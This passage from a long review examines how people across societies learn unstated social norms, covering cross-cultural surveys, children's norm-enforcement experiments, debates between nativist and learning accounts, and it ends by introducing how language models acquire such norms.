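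The survey also shows that norms change within a lifetime. Earlier ratings, from 2000 to 2003, were available for 22 of the societies. The overall pattern had hardly changed since then, but crying had become more acceptable in all 22, by an average of 0.56 points, and flirting had become less acceptable in 18.

### Tight and loose cultures

The older ratings came from a study of 33 nations that Gelfand and colleagues published in 2011. They called a culture tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviation from them, and loose if it has weak norms and tolerates more deviation. Pakistan and Malaysia were among the tightest nations in the study, and Ukraine and Estonia were among the loosest.

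The newer survey found a similar difference in overall strictness. Societies that gave more weight to care and liberty rated everyday acts as more appropriate overall. The published coefficient predicts a difference of about 0.9 points on the six-point appropriateness scale between Ethiopia, which scored lowest on this measure of values, and Sweden, which scored highest. The difference in ratings was larger for vulgar acts and smaller for inconsiderate ones, so a strict society is not necessarily equally strict about everything.

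If societies differed only in strictness, a newcomer would have very little to learn. Suppose two societies rank the 150 acts in the same order, from worst to best, but draw the line between unacceptable and acceptable in different places. The line could go in 151 places, and the newcomer could find it with eight yes-or-no questions by asking each time about an act in the middle of the remaining range. If she knew nothing about the order, she would have to ask about all 150 acts. Real societies don't share the order exactly, so eight questions would leave her with some mistakes, but she would still have a large head start.

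Strictness also depends on how people respond to a breach, and these responses differ between societies in ways that could mislead a newcomer. In a 2021 survey of 57 societies, Eriksson and colleagues asked how people should respond when someone breaks a norm. *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) reports that Germans in the survey thought it less appropriate to confront the person than Indians and Argentinians did, and more appropriate to gossip or do nothing.

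Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in one city object to about 60% of breaches, people in another object to about 20%, and nobody objects without cause. A newcomer does the same thing three times and nobody objects. In the first city, that silence is about 16 times as likely if the act is acceptable as if it is a breach, but in the second it is only about twice as likely. Someone who moves from the first city to the second and keeps interpreting silence the same way will become confident far too quickly that her behaviour is acceptable.

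Societies can also differ in who responds when someone breaks a norm. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes two studies of farming peoples. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, an analysis of 333 customary court cases found that people outside the dispute often played an important part, mainly in restoring relationships. Among the Mentawai of Indonesia, a study of 444 transgressions found no evidence that outsiders punished the offender. Victims and other aggrieved parties were more likely to demand a penalty. A Mentawai child would therefore learn very little from an outsider's indifference about whether an act was wrong.

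### Do people learn from the same evidence?

One result from the 90-society survey suggests that people in different societies may also draw different conclusions from what others do. Across the 150 combinations, the more common people thought an act was, the more appropriate they rated it, with a correlation of 0.84. This link was stronger in societies that gave more weight to care and liberty. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people there rely less on traditional authorities and more readily infer that a rare act is wrong.

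If they are right, a child in Sweden would learn more from what people commonly do than a child in Ethiopia would. But the ratings don't show whether people disapprove of an act because it is uncommon, since people also avoid acts that others disapprove of. To test this, researchers would have to tell people in several societies how common an unfamiliar act is, then ask whether it is acceptable.

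### How children respond when someone states a norm

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that varied what people heard and compared eight societies. It grew out of a puzzle from earlier research, which two of the researchers, Silk and House, describe in *How to become good*. In that earlier research, children chose between one treat each for themselves and another child, and two treats for themselves and none for the other. Young children chose in much the same way everywhere. At around seven to nine, their choices began to diverge and came to resemble those of local adults.

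Children might diverge like this because they learn differently in each society, or because they start paying attention to norms at the same age but the norms differ. To find out, the researchers first measured adults' views. Adults faced the same choice after watching a video in which a local person explained that both options were fine. They then watched two more videos, one calling the generous option "right and good to choose" and the other saying the same of the selfish option. Finally, they picked the video they thought was most correct. Adults were more likely to be generous in societies where more people picked the generous video, regardless of which video they picked themselves.

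More than 800 children aged 4 to 17 then watched one of the three videos before choosing. The video had little effect on the youngest children's choices, though they had passed tests showing they understood both the video and the choice. From about age six to eight, children who saw the generous video were more likely to be generous, and those who saw the selfish video were more likely to be selfish. This change with age was similar in all eight societies.

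That is good evidence that children in different societies come to act on norms at a similar age. It is weaker evidence about unstated norms, because an adult told the children what was right, so they didn't have to infer it. The results for the youngest children seem at odds with those from Leipzig, where three-year-olds told a puppet off for breaking a rule. This may be because the children here had to give up a treat to be generous, while correcting a puppet required no sacrifice. A four-year-old may know what the adult approves of but care more about the treat.

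Children accept some norms more readily than others. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), House and other researchers studied 603 children aged 4 to 14 from six societies, who could punish someone else's selfish or generous choice. According to ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020), one video said it was good to punish selfishness and bad to punish generosity, another said the opposite, and a third said that punishing either was OK. In four of the societies, children punished selfish choices more than generous ones by about age nine or ten. The video in favour of punishing selfishness also had more influence in those four societies. This may be because the children already knew that people around them disapproved of selfishness, which made the opposite message less persuasive.

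The sample limits comparison among the six societies. Four cities supplied 510 of the 603 children. The Shuar of Ecuador supplied 32, aged about 6 to 12, which is too few to trace how punishment develops with age among the Shuar.

### Correcting another child

Kanngiesser and colleagues tested whether 376 children aged five to eight, from eight societies, would enforce an arbitrary rule. The children learned from a video to sort 16 blocks that were red or blue and round or square, half of them by colour and half by shape. A man told them in their own language, "This is how you play this game." Each child later played with a partner who had learned the same rule, and then with a new partner who had learned the other rule. Neither child knew their rules differed, so the child watching saw a partner who seemed to be getting the game wrong.

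Children intervened about 3.5 times as often when the partner used the other rule. This difference appeared in every society, though the estimates for the two conditions overlapped in Leipzig. A child watching a partner break the rule intervened about ten times on average, counting words, gestures and attempts to move the blocks.

| Society | Children | Livelihood | What spoken protests were like |
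|---|---|---|---|
| Haiǁom, Namibia | 36 | Gathering, some wage work | Mostly commands |
| Kikuyu, Kenya | 48 | Farming, wage work | Mostly commands |
| Samburu, Kenya | 48 | Herding, wage work | Mostly commands |
| Quechua, Bolivia | 52 | Farming, wage work | Mostly commands |
| Wichí, Argentina | 48 | Crafts, some wage work | Mostly commands |
| La Plata, Argentina | 48 | Wage work | Commands and rules about equally |
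| Leipzig, Germany | 48 | Wage work | Commands and rules about equally |
| Pune, India | 48 | Wage work | Commands and rules about equally |

Haiǁom children intervened most and Leipzig children least. The researchers had expected city children to intervene most and the Haiǁom, who were hunter-gatherers until recently, to intervene least or not at all. Haiǁom children usually play without adult supervision, and often roughly, so they may have found it easier to correct another child.

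The difference in wording affects how to read the experiments with Max the puppet, where researchers treated talk of rules as better evidence of a norm than commands. Children in the five rural societies intervened at least as often as the children in Leipzig, so their wording probably reflects a different way of speaking to other children. Applying the researchers' standard to these results would therefore probably underestimate how well the rural children grasped the rule compared with city children. The result also suggests that studies in other societies should count gestures as well as words.

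Under pressure from the watching child, 20 of the 188 players switched to that child's rule. Their partners had intervened an average of 22 times, versus 9 for the partners of players who didn't switch. Most players kept to the rule they knew, as one would expect if they too thought they were playing correctly.

As in the study by House and colleagues, an adult had told the children the rule. The experiment therefore shows that children in eight varied societies enforce a conventional rule they have been taught, but not that they would infer one from watching someone. Only 18 to 26 children in each society watched a partner break the rule, so the ranking of societies is less certain than the overall effect.

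### Two peoples in the same villages

One drawback of comparing a German city with a Kenyan village is that the two places differ in wealth, schooling, climate and much else. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, avoided much of this problem by comparing two peoples who live side by side in two villages in the Republic of the Congo. The BaYaka are foragers who think anyone with food is obliged to share it. The Bandongo fish and farm, and for them the duty to share depends on kinship, age and what people owe one another. The two peoples also have norms for the meat, crops and labour they exchange with each other.

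The researchers asked 66 adults how they had learned to share. The table shows the main answers.

| How they learned | Bandongo, sharing with Bandongo | Bandongo, sharing with BaYaka | BaYaka, sharing with BaYaka | BaYaka, sharing with Bandongo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone told them | 63% | 43% | 13% | 10% |
| By watching or imitating | 23% | 34% | 77% | 71% |
| By themselves | 14% | 23% | 6% | 3% |

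One Bandongo woman recalled her father finding her eating a meal alone and explaining that she should give some to others. A BaYaka man said he had watched how older children shared. Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that the Bandongo need more explanation because their norms have more conditions. A child can learn to share with everyone by watching, but would find it harder to work out that one neighbour got fish because he is an in-law and another got none because he already owes a debt. BaYaka households also have less privacy, so children can watch more people share.

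The answers depend on what adults remember from childhood, and people probably remember being lectured better than being sent on errands. None of the BaYaka mentioned being sent to deliver food, although the researchers had seen children carrying plates to other households every evening. The difference between the two peoples may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table, but it seems too large for memory alone to explain.

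BaYaka children also have to learn from corrections that don't name anyone. Adults seldom reprimand an individual for failing to share. Instead, they blame bad sharing for an unsuccessful hunt, denounce selfishness in public speeches, or act out selfish behaviour as satire. A child who hears such a speech has to work out which acts it refers to. Satire probably makes this easier because it shows the act.

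The researchers also tried to measure when children learn the two kinds of norm. Pope-Caldwell, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2022) predicted in a published plan that children would learn to share within their own group before they learned to share with the other group. In the experiment, 179 people aged five and over chose between keeping two sweets and giving one to an anonymous person from either group. Lew-Levy and colleagues found no support for the prediction and concluded that children learn both norms by middle childhood.

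The data can't really support that conclusion. The researchers estimated the age at which children's choices had almost finished shifting to adult ones. Their average estimates were between 11.5 and 13.3 years, but the plausible range for each was 12 to 14 years wide. Their model estimated that children would share 42% of the time before any learning, and adults in the four combinations of groups shared between 36% and 45% of the time. If adults choose much as untaught children would, researchers can't tell from people's choices when the learning happened.

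The low rates also suggest that the game did not bring the norm to mind. BaYaka adults regard sharing as a duty, yet they gave away a sweet only about 40% of the time. In daily life they share with people they know, who can ask for a portion, whereas the recipient in the game was an anonymous person represented by a coloured figurine. Lew-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that such games may not reflect how people share where they mostly deal with others they know. The same doubt applies to some of the societies that House and colleagues studied, though children in that study at least learned from videos which norm was relevant.

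People can also adjust to new norms about sharing later in life. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes research by Smith and colleagues on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who often move between camps. Camps continued to differ in how much their members gave to a common pool, even as the members changed. The most likely explanation is that newcomers start to give as much as others in the camp do.

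### Copying useless steps

Researchers disagree about whether children everywhere copy useless steps in a demonstration. Nielsen and Tomaselli reported in 2010 that Bushman children in the Kalahari copied such steps in much the same way as children in a large industrial city, and they suggested that this behavior, called over-imitation, might be universal. Berl and Hewlett reported in 2015 that children of the Aka, a forager people in the Central African Republic, copied them much less.

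Forager children may still learn a lot by watching, despite the low rate among the Aka. Most of the BaYaka, who live nearby and have a similar way of life, said they learned to share by watching. The low rate may instead reflect how Aka adults teach. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite research by Boyette and Hewlett in which Aka adults reserved explicit instruction for practical skills such as getting food, and taught social norms through teasing and disapproval. A child used to this might assume that an adult demonstrating a task is teaching a skill, and leave out any step that does nothing.

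Researchers could test this explanation by having other children tease someone who leaves out the useless step. If Aka children then began to copy the step, they would be as ready as city children to treat a pointless step as a norm, but would need different evidence that it was one. If they still left it out, the difference from the Kalahari results would be harder to explain. Two forager peoples, one that copies useless steps and one that mostly doesn't, are too few to show what is typical of foragers or of humans in general.

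### Finding a pattern without schooling

Learning a norm by watching requires finding the rule behind a few examples. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* (Pitt, Leib and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 141 children aged 3 to 13. Some lived in the United States, but most were Tsimane', the Bolivian people who also took part in the experiments with objects in doorways.

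In the first experiment, an adult moved coloured balls into bins four times according to a pattern, such as alternating red to the left and blue to the right. The children then continued without instructions or feedback and reproduced an average of 82% of the pattern's features. When they departed from the adult's pattern, they usually followed one of their own. One child, for example, put the colours in the correct bins but moved all the blue balls first and then all the red ones.

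To check that the children were following rules, Pitt and colleagues hid one ball at a time from each child's sequence. A computer model searched for a short program that would produce the rest of the sequence, and used it to predict the hidden ball. Its predictions were correct about 90% of the time for children who had not yet mastered counting. It predicted the sequences of 95 of the 97 children better than models that used only how often each ball appeared or which balls tended to follow one another. The program model also did best for the 21 children who had never been to school.

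A child could have done well in that task partly by repeating the adult's movements. In the second experiment, 43 Tsimane' children therefore saw patterns of coloured shapes and had to make a similar pattern with different shapes, more kinds of shape or a longer row. A child who had seen two shapes alternate might have to fill six spaces using three new shapes, and nothing in the original pattern showed where the third shape should go. Almost half of the children's patterns matched one of the answers the researchers had defined as correct, and the rest needed between one and six changes to match one.

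Children with more schooling came closer to those answers, and every child in this experiment had at least a year of school. The evidence from unschooled children therefore comes only from the easier task with the balls. Still, many of them continued a sequence they had seen for only a few seconds, and a simple habit of copying doesn't explain well how they continued it.

Pitt and colleagues suggest that the same ability helps children learn social norms. It would help with norms that have a regular structure, such as the order in which people receive food. But nobody disapproved when a child put a ball in the wrong bin, and the researchers didn't ask whether other people ought to follow the pattern. The study shows that children in two very different societies can work out an abstract rule from a few examples, but it doesn't show that they treat the rule as a norm.

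### Results from only one or two countries

Much of the research on how people infer unstated norms has been tested even less in other countries. Kanngiesser and colleagues note that earlier experiments on children's protests included only middle-class families in Europe and North America. The study of Turkish toddlers may be a partial exception. The table lists some of the main results from earlier sections and where the participants lived.

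| Result | Country |
|---|---|
| Three-year-olds infer a rule from one deliberate act | Germany |
| Infants seem to expect a group to reject someone who acts differently | Germany |
| Children use a few scenes to predict how people in a neighbourhood will behave | United States |
| Adults distinguish a norm from a personal desire | United States |
| Adults think first of options that are good in general | United States |
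| Parents report that their children use loopholes | United States |
| Adults take an object in a doorway as a request to stay out | United States and Bolivia |

Some of these experiments would be hard to repeat elsewhere. Kanngiesser and colleagues chose children aged five and over because younger ones at some of the rural sites were often too shy to take part. If a researcher ran the trash-bag experiment with three-year-olds at those sites, very few might protest, simply because they didn't want to speak to a stranger's puppet. The pupil measurements used with infants avoid this problem because the infants only have to watch.

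Results are most likely to vary between societies when they depend on what a learner expects before seeing any examples. In the island experiment by Partington and colleagues, most young children assumed that a rule covered everybody, even when only one group had broken it. That assumption is sensible for a child who has mostly met rules that apply to everyone. A Bandongo child grows up with sharing norms that differ for elders, in-laws and BaYaka partners, and may expect a new rule to be narrower. A BaYaka child in the same village, who has learned to share with everyone, may expect it to be broad. If the two children started from these different expectations but responded to the size of the group in the same way, they would use the same method of learning but reach different conclusions from the same four examples.

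## What the ability rests on: innate structure, general learning or a shared way of life

Researchers agree that the BaYaka child and the Bandongo child both have to learn who is owed food, but they disagree about what a child brings to that learning. She may be born with part of a moral code, with a special readiness to learn whatever code she encounters, or with little more than a general ability to learn. Some philosophers doubt that any of these would be enough for a listener who did not share the speaker's way of life.

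### A grammar of morality

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks children are born with much of their moral code. His *Universal moral grammar* (2007) models the study of moral judgment on the study of language. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that children master grammar from too little evidence to have learned all of it, so some of it must be innate. Mikhail applies this reasoning, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, to morality.

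Some of the evidence comes from puzzles about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody acts. Most people say a bystander may turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most also say he may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Mikhail explains these answers with two legal rules that people apply without realising it. One forbids intentional battery, which is deliberate harmful contact without the victim's consent. The other, the principle of double effect, sometimes permits harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means of doing it. To apply these rules, a person must work out which parts of an act were its goal, its means and its side effects.

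*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reports three experiments in which 125 adults judged whether various actions were permissible. Their judgments largely agreed, but their justifications varied widely, and they consistently failed to state the principles their judgments seemed to follow. Many were puzzled when a small change of wording reversed their intuition. The paper concludes that one generation can't be explicitly teaching these principles to the next, and proposes that they come from an innate faculty.

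That conclusion is premature, because people can also learn a pattern from examples even when nobody could put it into words. The adults who learned a foreign culture's norms by trial and error relied partly on pattern recognition, and nobody explained their mistakes to them.

Mikhail has a better argument in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, a reply to the philosopher Chandra Sripada. He says Sripada's criticism treats moral learning as picking up simple commands such as "share your toys". Even young children seem to know something closer to a legal code, with abstract concepts of crimes, accidental injuries, agreements and acting on someone else's behalf. If someone in the office breaks the accountant's mug, her colleagues will react differently depending on whether the person threw it, knocked it over while looking at a phone, dropped it after being pushed, or used it to put out a fire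 in the wastepaper bin, though few of them were ever taught these distinctions.

The argument still needs a premise about how much evidence children get, and that amount has to be measured. Mikhail himself wrote in 2007 that the initial evidence gave the theory "at least modest support".

### What a general learner starts with

Nichols offers the most developed alternative, arguing that children have plenty of evidence and learn norms from it through ordinary statistical learning. The theory even covers the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. As May explains it, the harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so the size principle favours the narrower rule, which prohibits only intended harm, unless the child meets evidence for a wider one.

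Suppose, to use invented numbers, four-fifths of the harms that people knowingly cause are intended and the rest are side effects. If a rule covers both kinds and adults scold violations at random, each scolding has a 0.8 chance of being for an intended harm. If the rule covers only intended harm, the chance is 1. Twenty scoldings in a row for intended harm would favour the narrower rule by a factor of 1.25²⁰, or about 87 to 1.

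A real child would seldom hear twenty such scoldings in a row, because adults also complain about side effects, such as when a football was bound to hit the window. One such complaint rules out the narrow rule. The child then needs a rule that forbids some side effects and allows others, depending on how much good the act did and what else the person could have done. The size principle can help her choose between such rules once she has thought of them. A nativist will say that thinking of them was the difficult part, and that showing how statistics could produce a moral rule doesn't show that children acquire it that way. Heyes, who is sympathetic to Nichols, also notes that the theory assumes children inherit the concepts of agent, intention and cause.

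The theory is better at explaining how a child tells a local norm from a universal one. May gives the example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month, then sees films in which it is a summer month. She can reconcile the two by deciding that the season depends on where one is. Similarly, if respectable people disagree about marrying cousins but all condemn theft, she has reason to treat the norm about cousins as local and the norm against theft as general.

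Nichols relies heavily on adults telling children the rules, and remarks that only "a sadistic parent" would teach by reinforcement instead. This reliance is a serious limitation in explaining how children learn unstated norms. May points out that parents who forbid lying rarely list the exceptions. A child learns that white lies are an exception partly because nobody punishes them, and partly because she finds that hearing one doesn't hurt much. May also suggests that AI could test the theory, since a system that failed to learn moral rules under the same conditions as children would be some evidence against it.

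It is hard to tell whether even a single assumption is innate. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) start from the fact that every act has many effects. A student who raises her hand signals that she wants to answer, makes a small breeze, and may hit someone who has just stood up. Onlookers conclude at once that she meant to signal. In experiments with adults and preschoolers, the researchers found that when an act has one good and one bad effect, people presume the actor intended the good one unless they learn otherwise.

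The paper leaves open whether children inherit this presumption or build it up from simpler cases, although Mikhail is one of its authors. It cites earlier work on infants who watched someone pull a cloth with a toy on it. Ten-month-olds took the toy to be the goal only if they had already seen the same person reach for it. Twelve-month-olds did so without having seen this. The change looks like learning, but assuming that someone wants a toy rather than a cloth is very different from presuming that someone is innocent.

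### An evolved readiness for norms

A weaker kind of nativism holds that culture supplies the content of norms. Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture-gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, propose that human genes and cultures have shaped each other, and that people have evolved a psychology for norms as a result. Once groups enforced standards of behaviour, someone who was slow to work them out would have lost allies, mates and food. Selection would therefore have favoured people who expected there to be norms, learned them quickly and cared about keeping them. Since norms differed between groups and changed over time, a readiness to learn them would have been more useful to inherit than a fixed list.

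Most of these researchers build on a model that Sripada and the philosopher Stephen Stich published in 2006. It has two innate mechanisms. An acquisition mechanism detects behaviour that suggests a norm and infers the rule, and an execution mechanism stores the rule and makes people want to obey it and punish those who don't.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose group in Leipzig ran the daxing experiments, also argues for an evolved readiness, but on different grounds. On his account, early humans had to forage together to survive, and partners came to share standards for how each should do their part. In larger groups, people later extended the partners' sense of "we" to everyone who shared their customs. Children similarly move from joint activities with one partner in their second year to the norms of a group at about three. Heyes observes that, in this theory, children build their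 understanding through such activities rather than using a ready-made mechanism for processing rules.

The comparison with chimpanzees is a large part of the case. Jensen and colleagues report that one-year-olds point to show an adult where a lost object is, though they gain nothing by it. Material rewards make young children less inclined to help, and measurements of two-year-olds' pupils suggest that they want the person to be helped, whether or not they do the helping. Chimpanzees also hand over objects that are out of reach and open doors for one another. But when chimpanzees could get food either for themselves alone or for a groupmate as well, at no loss to themselves, several studies found no preference for feeding both. These findings are about concern for others, which is only one of the things a norm learner needs.

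The best evidence for a readiness specific to norms is that small children find norms where there are none, as some did with the snail shell. Also, in the eight societies House and colleagues studied, children began at about the same age to act on what an adult said was right, even though the adults' own norms differed between societies.

Heyes doubts that such facts are evidence of an innate mechanism for norms. Reading is important and changes people's lives, but writing is too recent for anyone to have inherited a mechanism for reading. Norms may exist everywhere because all societies face similar problems of cooperation and have members who learn in similar ways. People also punish breaches less selflessly than laboratory games suggest. In the laboratory, the experimenter is always watching. In more natural settings in Western countries, people who are not being watched seldom accept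 a loss to punish a stranger for wronging someone else.

Heyes also argues that a mechanism dedicated to norms should keep what people do separate from what they ought to do, but people mix the two all the time. In one experiment that Heyes describes, adults saw imaginary hunting tools called "stagnars" in various lengths, with a note on how good each was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar combined the common length with the length that was good for hunting. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another.

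This last objection is weaker than the others. People avoid most of what their group forbids, so how common an act is provides evidence about whether it is allowed, and an evolved mechanism that ignored this evidence would work poorly. Heyes replies that nativists would have to say when such errors used to be beneficial, and show that people still make them in the same conditions. But the stagnar result suggests that people treat what is common as correct well beyond social life.

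### Learning to have norms

Heyes argues that children learn both norms and the idea of a norm from other people. In her view, they inherit a "starter kit" that helps them learn everything else too. It includes a larger capacity for learning than other primates have, an inclination to attend to faces and voices, and a strong response to smiles and praise.

Heyes's account has two stages. In the first, small children conform out of habit and because others have rewarded them, without needing any idea of what is proper. A Victorian child, for example, stood up whenever an adult entered the room, and adults smiled. After enough repetitions, standing up would have become automatic and pleasant in itself, so the child no longer needed the smiles. In the second stage, children learn the idea of what is proper from years of hearing adults say what people must, may and should not do. Heyes calls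 the result a cognitive gadget, a way of thinking that, like reading, children put together through social interaction. On this account, guilt and righteous indignation are partly learned in the same way.

In support, Heyes cites brain research in which learning that others share one's opinion activates the same reward system as food or money. A later study found that people rely on the same dopamine-dependent processes whether they are learning a group's preferences or which of two boxes earns points. But these findings show only that the two kinds of learning share a way of registering success. Someone who enjoys both praise and winning at chess may use one reward system for both, but she still needs quite different ideas to choose a good chess move than to come up with an acceptable excuse.

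Heyes's account defines normative behaviour as complying, enforcing and commenting, so that researchers need not assume rules in the head. Critics also object that compliance already presupposes a rule to comply with, a complaint Heyes (2022) takes up in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*. The original account counts an act as compliance if it fits what the group rewards, punishes or says. An observer can apply that definition, but it doesn't explain how a child gets from "this makes people smile" to "this is what one ought to do". Hearing adults say "you mustn't" will not give her the idea of obligation unless she can already tell it from "I don't want you to". Westra and Andrews (2023) broadly accept both Heyes's criticisms and the idea of a gadget, but think that a wider range of psychological and ecological processes contributes.

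Heyes and Mikhail agree about which evidence would settle whether the ability is inherited or learned. If children's surroundings contain too little information to explain what they know, they must have inherited some of it, and if there is enough, they may have learned it. Heyes points out that children pick up a great deal that nobody sets out to teach. For example, when Western parents read picture books with their children, they mention fairness more often when explaining why someone should help members of their own group than when explaining why someone should help outsiders. But nobody has counted what a child hears and sees by the age of four and worked out whether a general learner could learn the distinctions Mikhail describes from it, so both sides are guessing how much information children get.

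### The game with dice

The philosophical argument from background would apply even if children inherited very little. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone asking him to teach the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice when he gave the order. The speaker can truthfully say that he didn't mean dice even if he never thought of them.

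It is true because of facts about the speaker, such as how he would have answered if asked and what he thinks is good for children. A listener can't learn these from the words of the request. Adding "no dice" would not help much, since it would rule out snakes and ladders, which he would probably have welcomed, and still allow poker.

Searle, who imagined the customer ordering a steak, generalized from such examples, first in essays of 1978 and 1980. He argued that the literal meaning of an order never determines on its own what counts as carrying it out, which he called the order's conditions of satisfaction. "Cut" means the same in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet someone who runs a lawnmower over the cake has not done what was asked. Neither has someone who slices the lawn with a knife, unless he works for a firm that sells turf. As with the steak, a longer order would only add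 words that need the same help. Searle concluded that this help, which he called the Background, must consist of abilities and habits, such as knowing how to go about eating a cake, because it can't consist of further sentences or beliefs.

The argument is convincing about instructions, but it leaves open whether a learner could acquire the right habits. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, which they learned from seeing it, but could never write a description that would let a stranger do the same. Searle himself distinguished a deep Background, which all humans share because of their biology, from local practices that differ between cultures. Everyone has to learn the local practices, which nobody learns as a list.

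Another of Wittgenstein's examples is harder to answer. A pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does so correctly up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and when the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. Every number he wrote up to 1,000 fits his rule as well as the teacher's. People rarely diverge like this, and Wittgenstein thought their agreement rested on shared natural reactions and a shared form of life, which no further instruction could replace.

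In the number series, a general preference for shorter rules is enough to make a learner choose "add two" over "add two up to 1,000 and four after that", whatever the learner's form of life. That preference doesn't help with the children's game, because "no gambling" is no simpler than "no board games". A listener prefers "no gambling" only because he knows something about money, children and what worries parents. He could have learned all of that. But if he cares about different things or sorts games differently, he may extend the same examples to new games as confidently and as wrongly as the pupil extended the series.

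### When the background differs

Some people make inferences much as others do but have had different experiences or notice different things. If a shared background matters, these people should have trouble with unstated norms that others find obvious, and others should have similar trouble understanding them.

Autistic people often say that they find unspoken social rules hard to pick up, but the research does not suggest that they cannot understand norms. The psychologist James Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children, including those who failed standard tests of understanding other people's false beliefs, distinguished moral breaches from conventional ones. In 2014, Callenmark and colleagues gave short stories about everyday social behaviour to 19 autistic and 19 non-autistic adolescents. The two groups did about equally well when choosing from a list of answers, but in an open interview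 about the stories, the autistic adolescents showed less awareness of what was socially at issue and took the characters' perspectives less often.

Participants could recognise the relevant norm in a list of answers, but in an interview they had to think of it themselves. The autistic participants seem to have known the norms well enough to recognise them, but to have differed in what came to mind unprompted. With so few participants, though, the test could have missed a modest difference in knowledge. The interview results also depended on how people chose to talk to a researcher.

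In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each is failing to understand someone whose experience differs from their own. He called this the double empathy problem and said psychologists had described only the autistic person's failure. In 2016, Sheppard and colleagues tested the non-autistic side by filming autistic and non-autistic people's reactions to four events and asking non-autistic viewers which event each person had experienced. The viewers guessed less accurately when the person was autistic, although they rated the two groups as equally expressive for three of the four events.

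If misunderstanding comes from a mismatch, autistic people should understand one another well. Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 72 adults who passed a story along chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more, which fitted Milton's theory well. In 2025, however, a larger study by Crompton and other researchers, with 311 participants, found no difference between the three kinds of chain. The mismatch effect remains uncertain, at least for passing on a story, but neither study suggests that autistic people communicate badly among themselves. Nobody in these chains had to infer a norm, so a more direct test would have one person make an underspecified request of another.

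Migrants have a different local background from their neighbours but share whatever all humans have in common. What all humans share helps with broad judgments about which everyday acts suit which places. It helped the students in Singapore much less with the detailed question of when Americans would give way to a friend. Americans may also have disagreed about some of those situations, which would have made the answers hard for anyone to predict.

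Age may affect how far a newcomer adopts the local way of life. Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011) studied people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Those who arrived young identified more with Canadian culture the longer they had lived there, but those who arrived as adults did not. Identifying with a culture isn't the same as knowing its norms, though, since a person can feel foreign and still know how to behave in a queue.

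The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) studied a case in which differences in knowledge hardly explain who followed a rule. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets. All of them could read the signs, but those from countries with more corruption ran up far more unpaid tickets. When the city gained the power to confiscate their diplomatic plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98%. The diplomats had understood the rules all along but differed in how much they cared about following them when nobody enforced them.

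### Which parts are general

The evidence does not favour a single answer for the whole ability. It supports different answers for its parts, some more firmly than others.

| Part of the ability | What it seems to depend on | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing rival rules against examples | General inference | Adults widened a rule's scope as the group breaking it grew, as the size principle predicts |
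| Finding a pattern in a few examples | General inference | Schooled and unschooled children in two very different societies did it |
| Inferring a norm from detours | General inference, given people's goals | A simulated agent with no human upbringing found about four norms in five |
| Thinking of the right candidate rules | Human priors, of disputed origin | Children who stated a rule for themselves rarely chose an arbitrary subset of people |
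| Expecting a norm at all | Human priors, of disputed origin | Three-year-olds inferred a rule from an improvised action with junk |
| Knowing local customs and what people want | Experience | Students in Singapore began at chance on American norms |
| Having the relevant option or norm come to mind | Experience, perhaps also attention | Surgery patients in a thought experiment listed dinners they couldn't eat; autistic adolescents did better with a list of answers |
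| Respecting the limit | Concern, or fear of sanctions | Children exploited loopholes they understood; diplomats ignored tickets until the city could punish them |

The evidence is most secure for the abilities attributed to general inference, but it applies only to learners who already have what the inference requires. The simulated agent, for instance, started with a list of possible norms, and an agent that had to come up with its own might do much worse. Drawing conclusions from what a teacher leaves out also relies on general inference, but the learner must know what the teacher was trying to list.

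"Human priors" covers what Mikhail, Nichols, Tomasello and Heyes disagree about most. Whether a very different learner could acquire these priors depends largely on who is right. If Heyes is right, people pass them on through talk and example, and a learner exposed to enough of both might pick them up. If Mikhail is right, a general learner could not easily extract part of what guides human judgment from the evidence. It would then agree with people on familiar cases but disagree on strange ones, like Wittgenstein's pupil after 1,000.

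Concern may affect what people learn as well as whether they comply. It seems the easiest part to separate from the rest, because loopholes and parking tickets both show people understanding a limit and disregarding it. But Heyes mentions that people with psychopathy, whose moral judgment is impaired, also learn less well from experience in general. Their trouble may lie in learning rather than indifference, or someone who doesn't mind other people's distress may miss much of the evidence that teaches everyone else. The diplomats' parking tickets don't help decide between these explanations, because the diplomats had learned their norms long before they arrived in New York.

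## How language models do on the same problems

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, and companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It has no direct experience of queues, but its training text contains many descriptions of them, complaints about people who jump them, and advice to foreigners on how to join one. If people pass on norms largely through talk, as Heyes thinks, a model should have learned a great many of them. It might still fail to learn a norm that nobody has written about or, while carrying out a task, fail to follow a norm it has learned.

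### Predicting what people find appropriate

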